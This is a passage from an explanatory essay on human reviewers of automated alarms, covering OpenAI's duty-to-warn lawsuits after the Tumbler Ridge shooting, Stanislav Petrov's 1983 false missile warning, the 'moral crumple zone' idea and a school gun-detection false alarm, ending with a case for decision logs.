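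The dispute over a duty to warn is about whether OpenAI should be held to the same standard as therapists. California requires psychotherapists to take steps to protect a reasonably identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports the company's argument that it should not have to meet that standard. Even if the judge applied it, the plaintiffs would probably need to show that the conversations pointed to particular victims. OpenAI's claim that no message mentioned the school would then be important.

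Outsiders can't yet check that claim. OpenAI wants the full chat history to remain sealed, arguing that publication could harm the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district object that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and they propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. On 17 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear the motion to move the cases to British Columbia and a request from the Wall Street Journal's publisher to open the records. The province has since elected a new government, and CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reports that the outgoing attorney general has asked the new government to continue the suit.

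A victory for the plaintiffs would give AI companies a strong reason to report more users. They would have to pay for missed threats, but a person who received a needless visit from the police might never learn which company had caused it. Company reviewers would then be in much the same position as the bail judges who fear blame only for the people they release. A victory for OpenAI would let the company keep deciding when to report a user. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should not regulate themselves and that the law should require them to report violent threats. Such a law would also need to penalise careless reports, or it would create the same incentive to report too many users.

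### Stanislav Petrov and the false missile warning

In both of these cases, the people who first judged the flag did not control what happened next. Neither did Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, but his judgment reached the people who did. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow when the computers indicated that an American missile was on its way, and then four more. The warning came from satellites designed to detect the heat of a launch. Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report to his superiors, and he had no power to fire anything. He told them that it was a false alarm.

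Petrov later explained his reasons in interviews, including one with David Hoffman for the Washington Post in 1999. He knew several things that the computers did not take into account:

- His training had taught him to expect a first strike with a great many missiles, so an attack with five made little sense.
- The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it.
- Staff who watched the satellites' pictures could not see a missile.
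- Ground radar, a separate system, had not confirmed an attack, although it could detect missiles only some minutes after their launch.

Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the satellites' false alarm. Radar is not susceptible to that error, so waiting for it gave the Soviet command a check whose errors were largely independent of the first system's. The number of missiles was also useful evidence, because five launches are improbable in a real first strike but quite possible when a detector malfunctions. The computers could report a launch with high confidence despite this evidence because they were not comparing the two explanations.

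Petrov put the chances that the alarm was real at about 50-50. His reasoning could also have been wrong, since an enemy might have fired a few missiles at Soviet command centres first. He turned out to be right, but that does not prove that every officer should dismiss a warning of a small attack as a malfunction.

In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed the popular claim that Petrov saved the world single-handedly. It said that neither side could have decided to launch on the evidence of one system, without confirmation from radar and other sources. The Russian government had an interest in making its nuclear command look safe. US-Soviet relations were also very tense in 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before the false alarm, and the leaders would have had only minutes to decide. Nobody can know what they would have done if Petrov had reported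 the alarm as a real attack.

By his own account, he reported the warning but changed its classification, which makes it a downward override within his job. Some versions instead say he disobeyed orders by keeping the warning to himself. Most of the details depend on his memory, because the incident became public only in the 1990s.

### The moral crumple zone

After a failure, people often blame whoever was closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received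 the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. The operators drew much of the blame for misreading the situation.

The idea therefore applies when a person had little control but received more of the blame than people who had more control. It fits the Kenwood principal fairly well. Omnilert and the district both said that the technology had worked as intended. The district's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators are expected to deal directly with central security staff. The remedies focused on what principals and police officers should remember. Yet the district had decided to send her gun alerts that she could not validate or cancel.

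She could have phoned the safety office before she called the officer, and it is fair to ask why she did not. But the system shows people an alarm before anyone has checked it, which made her mistake foreseeable, and retraining her does little to change that. Omnilert's reviewer, who made the first human check and verified the image as a gun, attracted less attention. The company said that most people would still take the object for a gun. The student, who had seen the image, said that it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has declined to publish the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer was careless or unlucky.

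So far, Tumbler Ridge does not fit the idea. The reviewers were the people closest to the flag, but most of the blame has fallen on the company and its executives. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes Altman apologising for not alerting the police. The plaintiffs cite the reviewers' judgment as evidence against the company. The blame might have fallen differently if the public had learned only that trained staff had examined the account and decided against a referral. But journalists reported a disagreement inside the company, so its leaders could not easily present the decision as one reviewer's mistake.

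Petrov's case fits only loosely, because there was no disaster to blame on anyone, but he still received a reprimand for failing to keep his log during the alarm. He believed that his superiors could not reward him without admitting the warning system's faults, which would have embarrassed the influential people responsible for it. If he was right, the system was again protected while its operator took the blame.

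A good log can make it harder to blame reviewers in this way. It would record what each reviewer saw and recommended, who made the final decision, and whether the next person received that decision. At Kenwood, the safety office could have seen from such a log, within minutes, that the principal had not read the cancellation. At OpenAI, a log would settle much of the argument over who overruled whom. But a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to write down less, so reviewers are unlikely to get this protection unless a regulator or a court requires it.
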